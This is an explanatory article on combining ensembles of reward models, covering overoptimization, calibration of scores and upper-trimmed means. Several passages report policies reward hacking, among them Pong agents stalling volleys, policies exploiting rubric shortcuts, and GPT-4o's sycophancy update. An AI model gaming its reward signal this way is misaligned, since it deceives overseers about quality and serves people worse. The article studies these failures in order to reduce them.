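# Combining an ensemble of reward models: removing optimistic outliers, weighting by confidence, and the problem of shared errors

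## Scoring answers with learned reward models

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number estimating how good people would judge the answer to be. Developers use these numbers to train language models and to choose among the answers a model writes. Some of these estimates are wrong. One protection is to train an ensemble, a set of reward models (its members) that all score the same answer, and to combine their scores with a cautious formula, such as one that drops the highest scores or lowers the combined score when the members disagree.

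Reward models are a tool for value learning, which means inferring what people want from data about them, such as their choices between two answers, instead of writing it down by hand. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) illustrated the need for this with a robot that has to scramble an egg. Most people can recognise a well-scrambled egg, but few could write a formula that measures this from the robot's sensor readings, and a formula that is only nearly right often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what the person wanted. Having a person grade every action would be impractical, because training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The researchers instead showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They fitted a reward model to the choices and used its output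 as the reward for training the robot. With 900 such comparisons, gathered in less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips without a hand-written reward.

### Fitting a score to people's choices

With language models, written answers take the place of the clips. A labeller reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. To train it, developers need a rule that connects numbers to choices, and the standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If r(A) is the score of answer A and r(B) the score of answer B, then

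P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))]

The chance that a person picks A over B depends only on the difference between A's score and B's. Equal scores give A a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

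Training adjusts the reward model to assign high probability to the choices people made. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observed choice. A choice the model rated at 95% adds 0.05 to the loss, and one it rated at 5% adds 3.0, so confident mistakes raise the loss most.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the result. The comparisons determine scores only for answers similar to the ones people compared. Scores for other answers are extrapolations, and these cause most of the problems with reward models.

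### Two ways to use a score

The policy is the model that writes the answers being scored. The simplest way to improve its answers is best-of-n, which draws n answers to the same prompt, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one. This requires no further training, and a larger n selects more strongly for high scores.

Researchers measure how far such selection moves a policy from its starting point with the KL divergence. It is the average, over the answers the new policy gives, of the logarithm of the new probability of an answer divided by its old probability. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n, many papers have computed it as

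log n − (n − 1)/n

which comes to about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this expression is an upper bound and not the exact value. Their counterexample is a model with just two possible answers, each with probability one half. However large n grows, selection can at most double the probability of the better answer, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when every single answer is so improbable that the n draws rarely contain the same one twice.

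Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm (often one called PPO, for proximal policy optimization) makes high-scoring answers more probable, over thousands of small steps. To keep the policy from drifting too far, developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the score:

reward used in training = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

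Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy in training and π₀ the policy it started as. The objective penalizes answers that have become much more probable than they were under π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The optimal policy under this objective multiplies each answer's probability under π₀ by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

If the score is the true reward (the quality the reward model is supposed to measure) plus some error, the multiplier in that form splits into one factor for each, and the policy moves towards overrated answers as strongly as towards good ones. Halving β squares both factors. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) worked out the resulting loss of true reward and showed that it grows as the errors get larger or the penalty gets weaker.

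### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is gaining a high score by exploiting errors in the reward model. It is usually called overoptimization when true reward falls while the score keeps rising. Christiano and colleagues encountered a case of reward hacking in 2017, when they trained on comparisons gathered only at the start of training. In the video game Pong, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves.

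An error in the score can be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so selecting by its score still picks the best one. Errors do harm when they are large on the answers that optimisation selects.

A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how that can happen to a reward model that looks sound. A policy has three possible answers. Two are ordinary, with probability 0.49 each and true quality 0.9 and 0.6. The third turns up 2% of the time and has quality 0.4, but it has a superficial feature that the reward model overrates. The scores come out at 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. On typical answers score and quality go together, and a check on a random sample would find little wrong. Best-of-n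 with these numbers gives the following averages:

| n | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With only a few draws, selection mostly replaces the mediocre answer with the good one. But a hundred draws nearly always include the bad answer, which is selected whenever it appears.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the item most. They also prove that under best-of-n, given some mathematical conditions, average true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. It can rise throughout, rise then fall, fall throughout, or fall then rise. A decline is common but not certain. Which of the four shapes appears depends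 on how the true reward varies with the score.

### The gold-model experiment

Tracking true reward during optimisation would take a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They defined this "gold" model's score as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a policy against a proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores throughout.

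The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, then levelled off and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that simple curves described the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d (a − b log d)

The constant a describes the early gain and b the later damage. In the best-of-n case, the peak is at d = a/(2b), and going beyond it makes the answers worse. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the damage, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. Policy size hardly mattered. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues considered this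 result sensitive to the training settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the downturn to answers unlike those in the training data, an explanation that matters for ensembles. If longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, for example, the proxy will keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. Random noise that was independent of quality and had a bell-shaped distribution would not cause a decline. Selecting on the score would then select partly for noise, so true reward would rise by less than the score, or half as much if noise and quality varied equally, but it would still rise.

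In an online discussion of the work, Gao, posting as leogao, listed three gaps between a reward model and what people want. The model may fail on unfamiliar answers, it may fit its data imperfectly, and the data may misrepresent what people intend, for instance because labellers pick whatever looks good to them. The experiment cannot capture the third gap because the gold model's labels are correct by definition, so real overoptimization may well be worse than these curves suggest.

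### Does the effect persist?

The 2022 experiment used older models, of the GPT-3 generation, but researchers still find the effect with current models and other kinds of score. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions. One language model judged each answer against a list of criteria during training, and a stronger judge from another developer served as the gold standard. On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On the scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. A constant bias in either judge could not explain why the scores diverged during training. Because the divergence could still come from errors in the gold judge that shift as the policy changes, Yang and colleagues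 also examined which criteria the training judge wrongly marked as met, and found signs of template-like shortcuts.

In mathematics, the gold judge is reliable because an answer is either right or wrong. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that with several reward models, best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose and then fell as n grew.

Training a reward model on more comparisons helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, rebuilt the gold-model set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and found that the highest gold score a proxy reached with best-of-n, at any n, grew in line with the square root of log M. Their theory implies that the KL divergence a developer can safely allow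 grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. Collecting fresh comparisons on the policy's latest answers also helps. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the cycle of labelling, reward-model training and policy training four times, and overoptimization shrank but did not disappear.

Products have shown related failures. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the changes weakened the influence of the main signal, according to the company's account in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*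 describes another case, in which training for a "Nerdy" personality unintentionally gave high rewards to metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, and the habit spread to the model's other modes.

### Why train several reward models

Well-trained reward models should give roughly the same scores to answers that resemble many people have already compared. For other answers, the data don't determine the score, so it depends on accidents of training such as the random starting values and the order of the examples. Two models trained separately should therefore err on different answers. Ensembles are used in the hope that disagreement among the members will show which scores are unreliable, and that an answer overrated by one member because of a flaw will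 gain little from the others.

Averaging several reward predictors dates back to the start of deep reinforcement learning from human choices. Christiano and colleagues normally trained three, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, then normalised their outputs and used the mean as the reward. They used disagreement to decide which clips to show people next, picking the pairs for which predictions varied most between predictors. The results were mixed, and on some tasks this method did worse than picking pairs at random.

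Monteiro Paes and colleagues have since shown that as the number of reward models k grows, a policy trained on their average earns close to the true reward of a policy trained on a perfect reward model, with a gap that shrinks like 1/√k. The proof depends heavily on the assumption that the models' errors cancel out on average for every answer. An error that all the models share stays in the average however many there are. Earlier, when asked in the same online discussion whether ten small reward models would beat one model ten times their size, Gao guessed that the small models would do a lot worse if developers simply trained each on a different split or shuffling of the data.

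### Too little data, or people who disagree

A reward model can be uncertain about a pair of answers for two reasons. It may have been trained on too few similar comparisons, which is called epistemic uncertainty. People may also disagree about which answer is better, in which case even a perfect model of their choices would predict close to an even split. This disagreement is one form of aleatoric uncertainty, which collecting more data does not remove.

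Suppose an ensemble has two reward models. If both estimate a 50% chance that a person prefers answer A, they agree that people are divided. If one estimates 95% and the other 5%, the average is still 50%, but at least one model is badly wrong. Only the second case shows up as disagreement within the ensemble, and only in that case can more labels be expected to resolve the uncertainty.

Human annotators typically agree with one another 60 to 75% of the time, according to earlier studies cited by Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Experiments usually imitate this disagreement with random noise. Coste and colleagues mislabelled 25% of their comparisons, and Aouad and colleagues drew labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, which reversed about a third of them. In Aouad and colleagues' experiment, the peak gold score followed much the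 same law as before, with a slightly looser fit. This kind of noise varies randomly around a single correct answer, so it averages out with enough comparisons.

When labellers want different things, no single true reward underlies their choices. If half like short answers and half like thorough ones, a reward model fitted to all of them learns a compromise that depends on who did the labelling. Every member of an ensemble can learn that same compromise and give nearly identical scores.

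## Building the members and putting their scores on one scale

An ensemble can expose an error only if at least one member doesn't make it, so the members have to differ. Developers can vary the random seed, the training data, the pretrained model each member starts from, or the model family.

### What differs between members

The way to build an ensemble with the least compute is to fine-tune one pretrained model several times with different random seeds. The result is called a finetune ensemble. Coste and colleagues built ensembles of five this way. Their training runs differed only in the starting values of the new output layer and the order of the training examples, both set by the seed. Fine-tuning five copies takes little compute compared with pretraining a single larger model.

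Training members on different parts of the data, as Christiano and colleagues did in their early experiments, also makes them more different from each other. Coste and colleagues decided against this because a reward model trained on fewer comparisons has a higher validation loss and performs worse.

In a pretrain ensemble, every member starts from a separately pretrained model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The runs differed only in their seed, which determined the initial parameters and the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary validation data, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points, but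 they often disagreed about which answer was best. When two of the largest models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 40% if they didn't.

Pretrain ensembles generally gave better results too, but few developers can pay for several pretraining runs. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained models so that others could avoid the expense. Developers can also combine models that different companies have already pretrained. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used four evaluators from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, although this did not prevent reward hacking. Each evaluator's score was the log-probability it gave to the word "Yes" when judging a solution, and the reward was the average of the four scores.

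Most ensembles have three to five members. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, a fourth member made a noticeable difference, but a fifth usually added little.

### Sharing most of the model

Separate members are expensive to run because every answer has to pass through all of them. Memory can be a tighter limit, since reinforcement learning has to hold the policy in memory as well as the reward models. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, compared three designs. If M is the number of parameters in the main network, L the number in an output layer and A the number in an adapter, an ensemble of k members needs:

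| Design | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Separate reward models | k(M + L) |
| One network with several output layers | M + kL |
| One network with several adapters and output layers | M + kL + kA |

Three members built on a 7-billion-parameter network need about 21 billion parameters in the first design and barely more than 7 billion in the second, where each extra member adds only an output layer of a few thousand parameters. But the second design's members all compute their scores from the same internal features, so if the network fails to represent a flaw in an answer, none of them can detect it.

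A low-rank adapter lets each member alter the shared network slightly. It leaves a weight matrix frozen and adds the product of two much thinner matrices to it. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536 numbers to train, about 0.4% as many.

Adapters didn't work well on a network that had never learned to predict rewards, so Zhang and colleagues first trained the whole network, with several output layers, on one set of comparisons, and then trained the adapters on another. With best-of-n, three adapter-based members did about as well as three separate models. Separate models needed too much memory for PPO, so the PPO experiment compared only adapters and separate output layers. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions scored out of ten, the policy trained with adapters averaged 4.35 and the one trained with only separate output layers averaged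 4.20. The reported uncertainty was about 0.1 on each figure, so this is weak evidence that adapters are better.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, reduced the cost of scoring further by averaging the members themselves. They fine-tuned up to ten reward models from one pretrained model, varying the data order, learning rate, dropout (the random switching-off of units during training) and the checkpoint each run started from. They then averaged each parameter across the runs:

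φ_WARM = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_k) / k

Here φᵢ stands for all the parameters of member i. The result is one reward model that takes no more compute to run than a single member, although a developer still has to train them all. Averaging works here because fine-tuning moves the members only a short way from their common starting point, and models with parameters between theirs turn out to be at least as accurate as the members are on average. Averaging the parameters of two unrelated networks would normally produce a network that doesn't work.

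Averaging the members' weights gives a different result from averaging their scores, because a network multiplies its weights together. Suppose a score is the product of two weights, one that detects a feature and one that rewards it. Both are 1 in a member that has learned the feature and 0 in a member that hasn't. The two members' scores average to 0.5, but averaging their weights first gives a score of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In Ramé and colleagues' simplified analysis, a feature that a training run learns with probability p counts in proportion to p when scores are averaged and p² when weights are. A quirk that one run in ten picks up therefore shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, but a feature that every run picks up still counts in full, even if it has nothing to do with quality. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every member relies on the length of a summary, the averaged model probably will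 too.

In Ramé and colleagues' main comparison, a policy trained against a reward model made by averaging the weights of six others beat one trained against the best single reward model 79.4% of the time. The language model that had labelled the training comparisons also judged the results, so the figure measures success by that model's standards, not people's. Averaging ten reward models delayed the policy's eventual decline but didn't raise its peak performance. To limit computing costs, Ramé and colleagues tested ordinary score averaging with only two members, so the experiment doesn't show how averaging six models' scores would compare with averaging their weights.

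A weight-averaged model gives one score per answer, so a developer can't drop the highest score or penalise disagreement between members. Keeping the original members for comparison would mean running the full ensemble again. Weight averaging also rules out members with different architectures or separate pretraining, which are most likely to make different errors.

### Routing between experts and merging them

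*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026; first released in December 2025) creates the variety inside a single network. Fu and Xue copy each feed-forward layer (one of the two main kinds of layer in a language model) into eight parallel versions, called experts. One expert processes every piece of text, with a fixed weight of 0.75. For each piece, a small router chooses two, four or six of the other seven, which share the remaining 0.25. After training on human comparisons, Fu and Xue merge the eight experts into one layer by taking a weighted average of their parameters. The always-active expert keeps its weight of 0.75, and they set the others' weights using 1,000 comparisons from the training data.

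They measured the cost with a 1.1-billion-parameter model:

| Design | Training time | Scoring time, relative to one model |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | about 1 hour | 1.00 |
| Ensemble of four | about 4 hours | 4.04 |
| Eight experts, not merged | about 1.5 hours | 2.39 |
| UMM-RM | about 2 hours | 1.00 |

The gains in quality are less clear. On comparisons of helpfulness, UMM-RM with six routed experts predicted 57.6% of choices correctly, against 55.0% for the average of four reward models. The single reward model is a poor baseline because its accuracy was 44.6%, which is below chance. GPT-4.1 nano then compared answers from the trained policies. The six-expert version won 22.0% of its comparisons with the four-model average, lost 17.6% and tied the rest, but the four-expert version lost more often than it won. Merging didn't always help. With six experts, the gold score generally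 kept rising under the unmerged model but peaked and then declined under the merged one. Fu and Xue note that they tested only fairly small models.

Even before merging, the network mixes the experts' outputs at every layer and produces a single score. The experts are therefore not ensemble members in the usual sense, and cautious aggregation has no separate scores to combine here either.

### The free constant for each prompt

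With separate members, there are several scores to combine, but they may not be on the same scale. Bradley-Terry training fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so if r(x, y) fits the comparisons, then so does

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

where C(x) can be any number and can differ from prompt to prompt. For a single reward model this is harmless, because best-of-n only compares answers to one prompt. The constant also cancels out of the optimal policy under a KL penalty, since it multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor. But two members can have very different constants for the same prompt, and that matters as soon as a rule compares their scores.

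Suppose two members score two answers to one prompt. Member 1 prefers A by one point and member 2 prefers B by two points, but member 2's scores happen to be much higher overall. Centring the scores means subtracting each member's average for the two answers:

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original scores | 2 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| B, original scores | 1 | 12 | 1 | 6.5 |
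| A, centred scores | 0.5 | −1 | −1 | −0.25 |
| B, centred scores | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

With the original scores, the minimum always comes from member 1, so the rule picks A and member 2 has no effect. With centred scores, it picks B. The mean picks B both times, because the constants shift both answers' means by the same amount. A median of the original scores can go wrong in the same way as the minimum, and a rule that drops the highest score would discard member 2 on every answer, whether or not it was too optimistic. The original scores also exaggerate the members' disagreement. They are 8 points apart on A and 11 on B, but the centred scores are only 1.5 apart on each.

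Eisenstein and colleagues fix this during training, with a penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. Written as a loss to minimise, with y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, it is

loss = −log P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) + η [r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻)]²

They set η to 0.01. Member 2's original scores sum to 22, so the penalty is 0.01 × 22² = 4.84. Lowering both scores by 11 removes the penalty and leaves the predicted choice unchanged. Models trained on ratings of single answers, such as whether a summary is factually accurate, don't need this correction because the ratings already fix the zero point.

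The penalty applies only to the training pairs, so the constants will match only approximately on new prompts. It also isn't standard practice. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, part of the documentation for its TRL training library, describes the penalty as optional and off by default. Anyone who builds an ensemble from downloaded reward models should therefore assume that the models' constants differ.

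Some similar-looking methods don't remove a constant that changes with the prompt. Subtracting a model's overall average score, for example, shifts every score by the same amount. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) penalises the sum of all the scores in a training batch, which covers many prompts. This discourages extreme scores, and their 8-billion-parameter reward model improved by more than 5% on difficult comparisons. But constants of +5 on one prompt and −5 on another would cancel out in the sum. Shrinking the differences between scores doesn't determine the constant either, as *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) points out for paired comparisons in general.

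Developers can also remove the constant C(x) after training. If every member scores the same reference answer to a prompt, subtracting that score from the member's other scores for the prompt cancels C(x) exactly. Subtracting the member's average over several answers, which best-of-n already provides, also cancels it and is probably more stable. Wu (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, showed that making the scores sum to zero gives the smallest total variance in the estimates.

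### Matching the spread of the scores

Members can also differ in how widely they spread their scores. If one member's scores vary four times as much as another's, it has about four times the influence on an average. The usual remedy is to standardise:

z = (r − m) / s

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of a member's scores on a fixed set of held-out answers. Because m is the same for all prompts, developers should remove the prompt constants first. They should also keep m and s fixed while they optimise the policy, so that the scale doesn't shift as the answers change.

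Standardising gives members the same spread, but it doesn't make their confidence accurate. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a three-point lead means people should prefer the higher-scoring answer 95% of the time. If they prefer it only 73% of the time, the member's score differences are three times too large, and dividing its scores by three corrects them. Developers can estimate this divisor for each member from held-out human choices. Both corrections depend on ordinary answers, so a member that looks well calibrated on those can still score an unusual answer far too high when the policy finds one later.

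### Why ranks are not enough

Replacing scores with ranks seems to avoid all these problems. Each member ranks the answers to a prompt, and the answer with the best average rank wins. Neither the constant nor the spread affects a member's ranking, and an absurdly high score counts only as a first place.

When ranks are averaged, the winner can depend on answers that have no chance of winning. Suppose two members prefer A to B and a third prefers B to A. A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A wins. Then add two poor answers, C and D. The first two members rank the four answers A, B, C, D, and the third ranks them B, C, D, A. A's average rank worsens to 2 while B's stays at 1.67. B now wins, even though every member still orders A and B as before. In best-of-n, drawing more answers can change the winner in this way.

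Ranks also hide the size of a difference. A lead of 0.01 points and a lead of five points can both count as one place. Among a hundred nearly equal answers, tiny errors can move an answer by dozens of places and make the members seem to disagree strongly. Ranks also can't show that all the answers are bad. They are more useful as a check on centred and standardised scores. If the two methods choose different answers, it's worth checking whether one member's large scores decided the result.

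## Removing the most optimistic scores

With the members' scores on one scale, a developer needs an aggregation rule, the formula that combines them into a single score. Overrating an answer can do more harm in best-of-n than underrating one, but the mean, the obvious choice, gives upward and downward errors of the same size equal weight. If a reward model badly underrates the best of a hundred answers, the loss is usually small because best-of-n picks the next best, whereas badly overrating the worst answer makes best-of-n pick it.

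### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler, two decision analysts, described this effect in 2006 and named it the optimizer's curse. Suppose three options are all truly worth zero, and someone estimates the value of each with a normally distributed (bell-shaped) error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who always takes that option gets, on average, 0.85 less than expected. The average disappointment rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten, according to figures reprinted in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). With a thousand options, it would be 3.24.

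Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that the curse holds whenever the estimates are right on average. The option with the highest estimate is chosen, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, while its true value is no higher. Its error (estimate minus true value) is therefore at least as large as the best option's. The best option's error averages zero, so the chosen option's error averages zero or more.

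The curse weakens when the options' true values differ, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. They gave three options true values of −1, 0 and 1, with the same errors as before. The best option then had the highest estimate 73% of the time. The 2006 paper put the average disappointment at 0.22, but a mistake in the simulation had made that figure too small. Smith and Winkler (2007) raised it to 0.54 in their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

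When reliability varies enough between options, the one with the highest estimate can predictably be the wrong choice, a 2012 result by Denrell and Liu that a comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* brings up. This applies to reward models, which are fairly reliable on ordinary answers and much less so on strange ones. A commenter on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* objects that people who optimise still do better on average than people who don't, and merely gain less than they hoped. That is right if all the estimates are equally reliable.

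Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate with a measured amount of scepticism. If true values vary around an average m with standard deviation τ, and the error in an estimate has standard deviation σ, Bayes' rule gives

adjusted estimate = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − m)

With m = 0 and τ = 1, an answer with an estimate of 3 and a σ of 0.5 keeps most of its score, at 2.4, while one with an estimate of 3.5 and a σ of 2 falls to 0.7. Someone who chooses by the adjusted estimates is no longer disappointed on average. If σ is the same for every answer, the adjustment lowers expectations but doesn't change the ranking. Ben-Haim's practical objection is that it is unclear where the probabilities would come from. For a reward model, σ is the hard one to find, because nobody knows how wrong the model is about an answer unlike any in its training data.

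More selection makes the problem worse. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved that if errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, best-of-n overstates the quality of the answer it picks by at most

√(2v log n)

on average, apart from any constant that applies to the whole prompt. Here v is a bound on the variance of the error in the combined score. For v = 1 the limit is 2.1 at n = 10 and 3.7 at n = 1,000. Averaging five members whose errors are independent and equally large divides v by five, which more than halves the limit. In robotics, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same tendency in models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. As the number of candidate actions grew, selection increasingly favoured those with overestimated scores.

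### Should a value learner be pessimistic?

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name *Goodhart's Curse* for this problem as it arises in value learning. A system that optimises a learned stand-in for human values will select options that are scored too highly, even if the stand-in's scores are right on average elsewhere.

Roger Dearnaley, in *Breaking the Optimizer's Curse*, argues that a capable system should allow for overestimation by optimising a cautious lower bound on value. Such a system would hold many hypotheses about the world and about what people value, each with a probability, so every action would have a spread of possible values. If it maximised the average of that spread, it would in effect try out its own overestimates one after another. This may be tolerable when mistakes do little harm, but not when one could be fatal.

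Dearnaley's example is a choice between a safe action worth +1 and a gamble. The system is 99% sure of a hypothesis on which the gamble is worth +10,000,002, and gives a 1% chance to one on which it is lethal and worth −1,000,000,000. Dearnaley puts the gamble's average at about 2, just above the safe action, but those numbers give about −100,000. Lowering the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.99% raises the average to about +1,000. The error supports the argument, because an average that changes sign over a hundredth of a percentage point is a poor basis for a decision with these stakes. A 99% lower bound on the gamble is −1,000,000,000, so the cautious system takes the safe action and looks for an easy way to learn more about the gamble.

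The bound should become stricter as the system considers more options. For 500,000 possible goals with independent uncertainties, Dearnaley suggests a 99.9999% lower bound, which is nearly five standard deviations below the mean if the uncertainty is normally distributed. Dearnaley calls the scheme a straw man and expects a statistician could improve it.

Dearnaley had first sketched the idea in an online comment. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, replied that it seemed to mix three mechanisms. The first is correcting for the optimizer's curse, which changes a decision only if the correction differs between actions, and Shah didn't see where those differences would come from. The second is the value of information, which gives a system that is unsure what people want a reason to ask them before acting, without needing an extra rule. The third is risk aversion, where designers deliberately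 build in caution. Shah thought this shouldn't be necessary in principle, since the other mechanisms can provide the same benefits, but that designers might still want it as a safety margin. Shah also objected more broadly that knowing how a system should reason doesn't tell anyone how to build a neural network that reasons that way. Dearnaley largely agreed that a sufficiently rational agent would already take all this into account.

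Both were discussing a system that reasons well. Best-of-n with a fixed set of reward models is much cruder. It can't ask anyone a question during selection, and it has no reliable probabilities for computing a corrected estimate. Built-in caution is therefore easier to defend here than for Shah's ideal agent. An ensemble also partly addresses Shah's question about the correction, because its members' scores differ more on some answers than on others, but five members are far too few to estimate a one-in-a-million bound.

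### The upper-trimmed mean

An optimistic outlier is a member's score that lies far above the other members' scores for the same answer. The upper-trimmed mean deals with outliers of this kind by dropping the highest t of the k scores and averaging the rest. If s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ s_k are the scores in ascending order, it is

T_t = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_(k−t)) / (k − t)

With t = 0, the rule gives the ordinary mean. With t = k − 1, only the lowest score, s₁, remains, so the rule gives the minimum. The rule drops the top t scores for every answer, including answers on which all the members are right, without testing whether those scores are outliers.

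If at most t members score an answer far too high, the upper-trimmed mean for that answer can't exceed the average score of the other members, however high the inflated scores are.

At least k − t members must be sound. The rule averages the k − t lowest scores in the ensemble, and no other set of k − t scores has a lower average. So the result is no higher than the average of the k − t lowest sound scores, which is no higher than the average of all the sound scores.

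The protection fails as soon as t + 1 members are inflated, because dropping t scores then leaves at least one inflated score in the average. If all t + 1 of them reach some very large value X, the remaining one adds X/(k − t) to the result, which grows without limit as X does.

The inflated members can differ from answer to answer. If one member overrates long answers and another overrates confident ones, dropping a single score still works as long as they don't both err on the same answer. The guarantee covers only upward errors, so one extremely low score can still pull the result down without limit. If the sound members' average is itself somewhat too high, the bound is too high by the same amount.

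Coste and colleagues point out that a policy can exploit the mean, which keeps every score, if even one member of the ensemble overrates an answer. The minimum, which keeps only the lowest score, is safe as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the answer.

### Three answers and five members

Suppose five members score three answers to the same prompt. Answer A is decent, with a true quality of 1, and the members score it 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8. Answer B is bad, with a true quality of −1, but it has a feature that the first member overrates. Its scores are 10, −1.2, −0.8, −1.0 and −1.0. Answer D is excellent, with a true quality of 3, but only the first member scores it close to that. Its scores are 3.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5.

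| | True quality | Mean | Highest score dropped | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| B | −1 | 1.2 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| D | 3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The mean ranks B first because one score of 10 outweighs low scores from four members. Dropping the highest score moves B to last place and makes its combined score equal to its true quality, but it also moves D below A. Every cautious rule in the table ranks A first, which is much better than B but still two points worse than D.

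The developer can't tell from the scores that the first member is wrong about B and right about D, because in both cases one member's score is much higher than the rest. The 10 is more extreme than the 3.5, so a developer could cap each score at, say, 4 and then take the mean. B would then average 0, and D would stay in first place at 1.1. The cap works here because it happens to fall between a deserved high score and a grossly mistaken one. A bad answer that scores 4 with one member and 0.6 with the others would average 1.28 and beat D.

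### Why not the median?

Statisticians usually trim both ends of a set of scores. A two-sided trimmed mean of five scores drops the highest and the lowest and averages the middle three. The median keeps only the middle score. These rules suit someone who wants the typical score and has no reason to think errors in one direction matter more.

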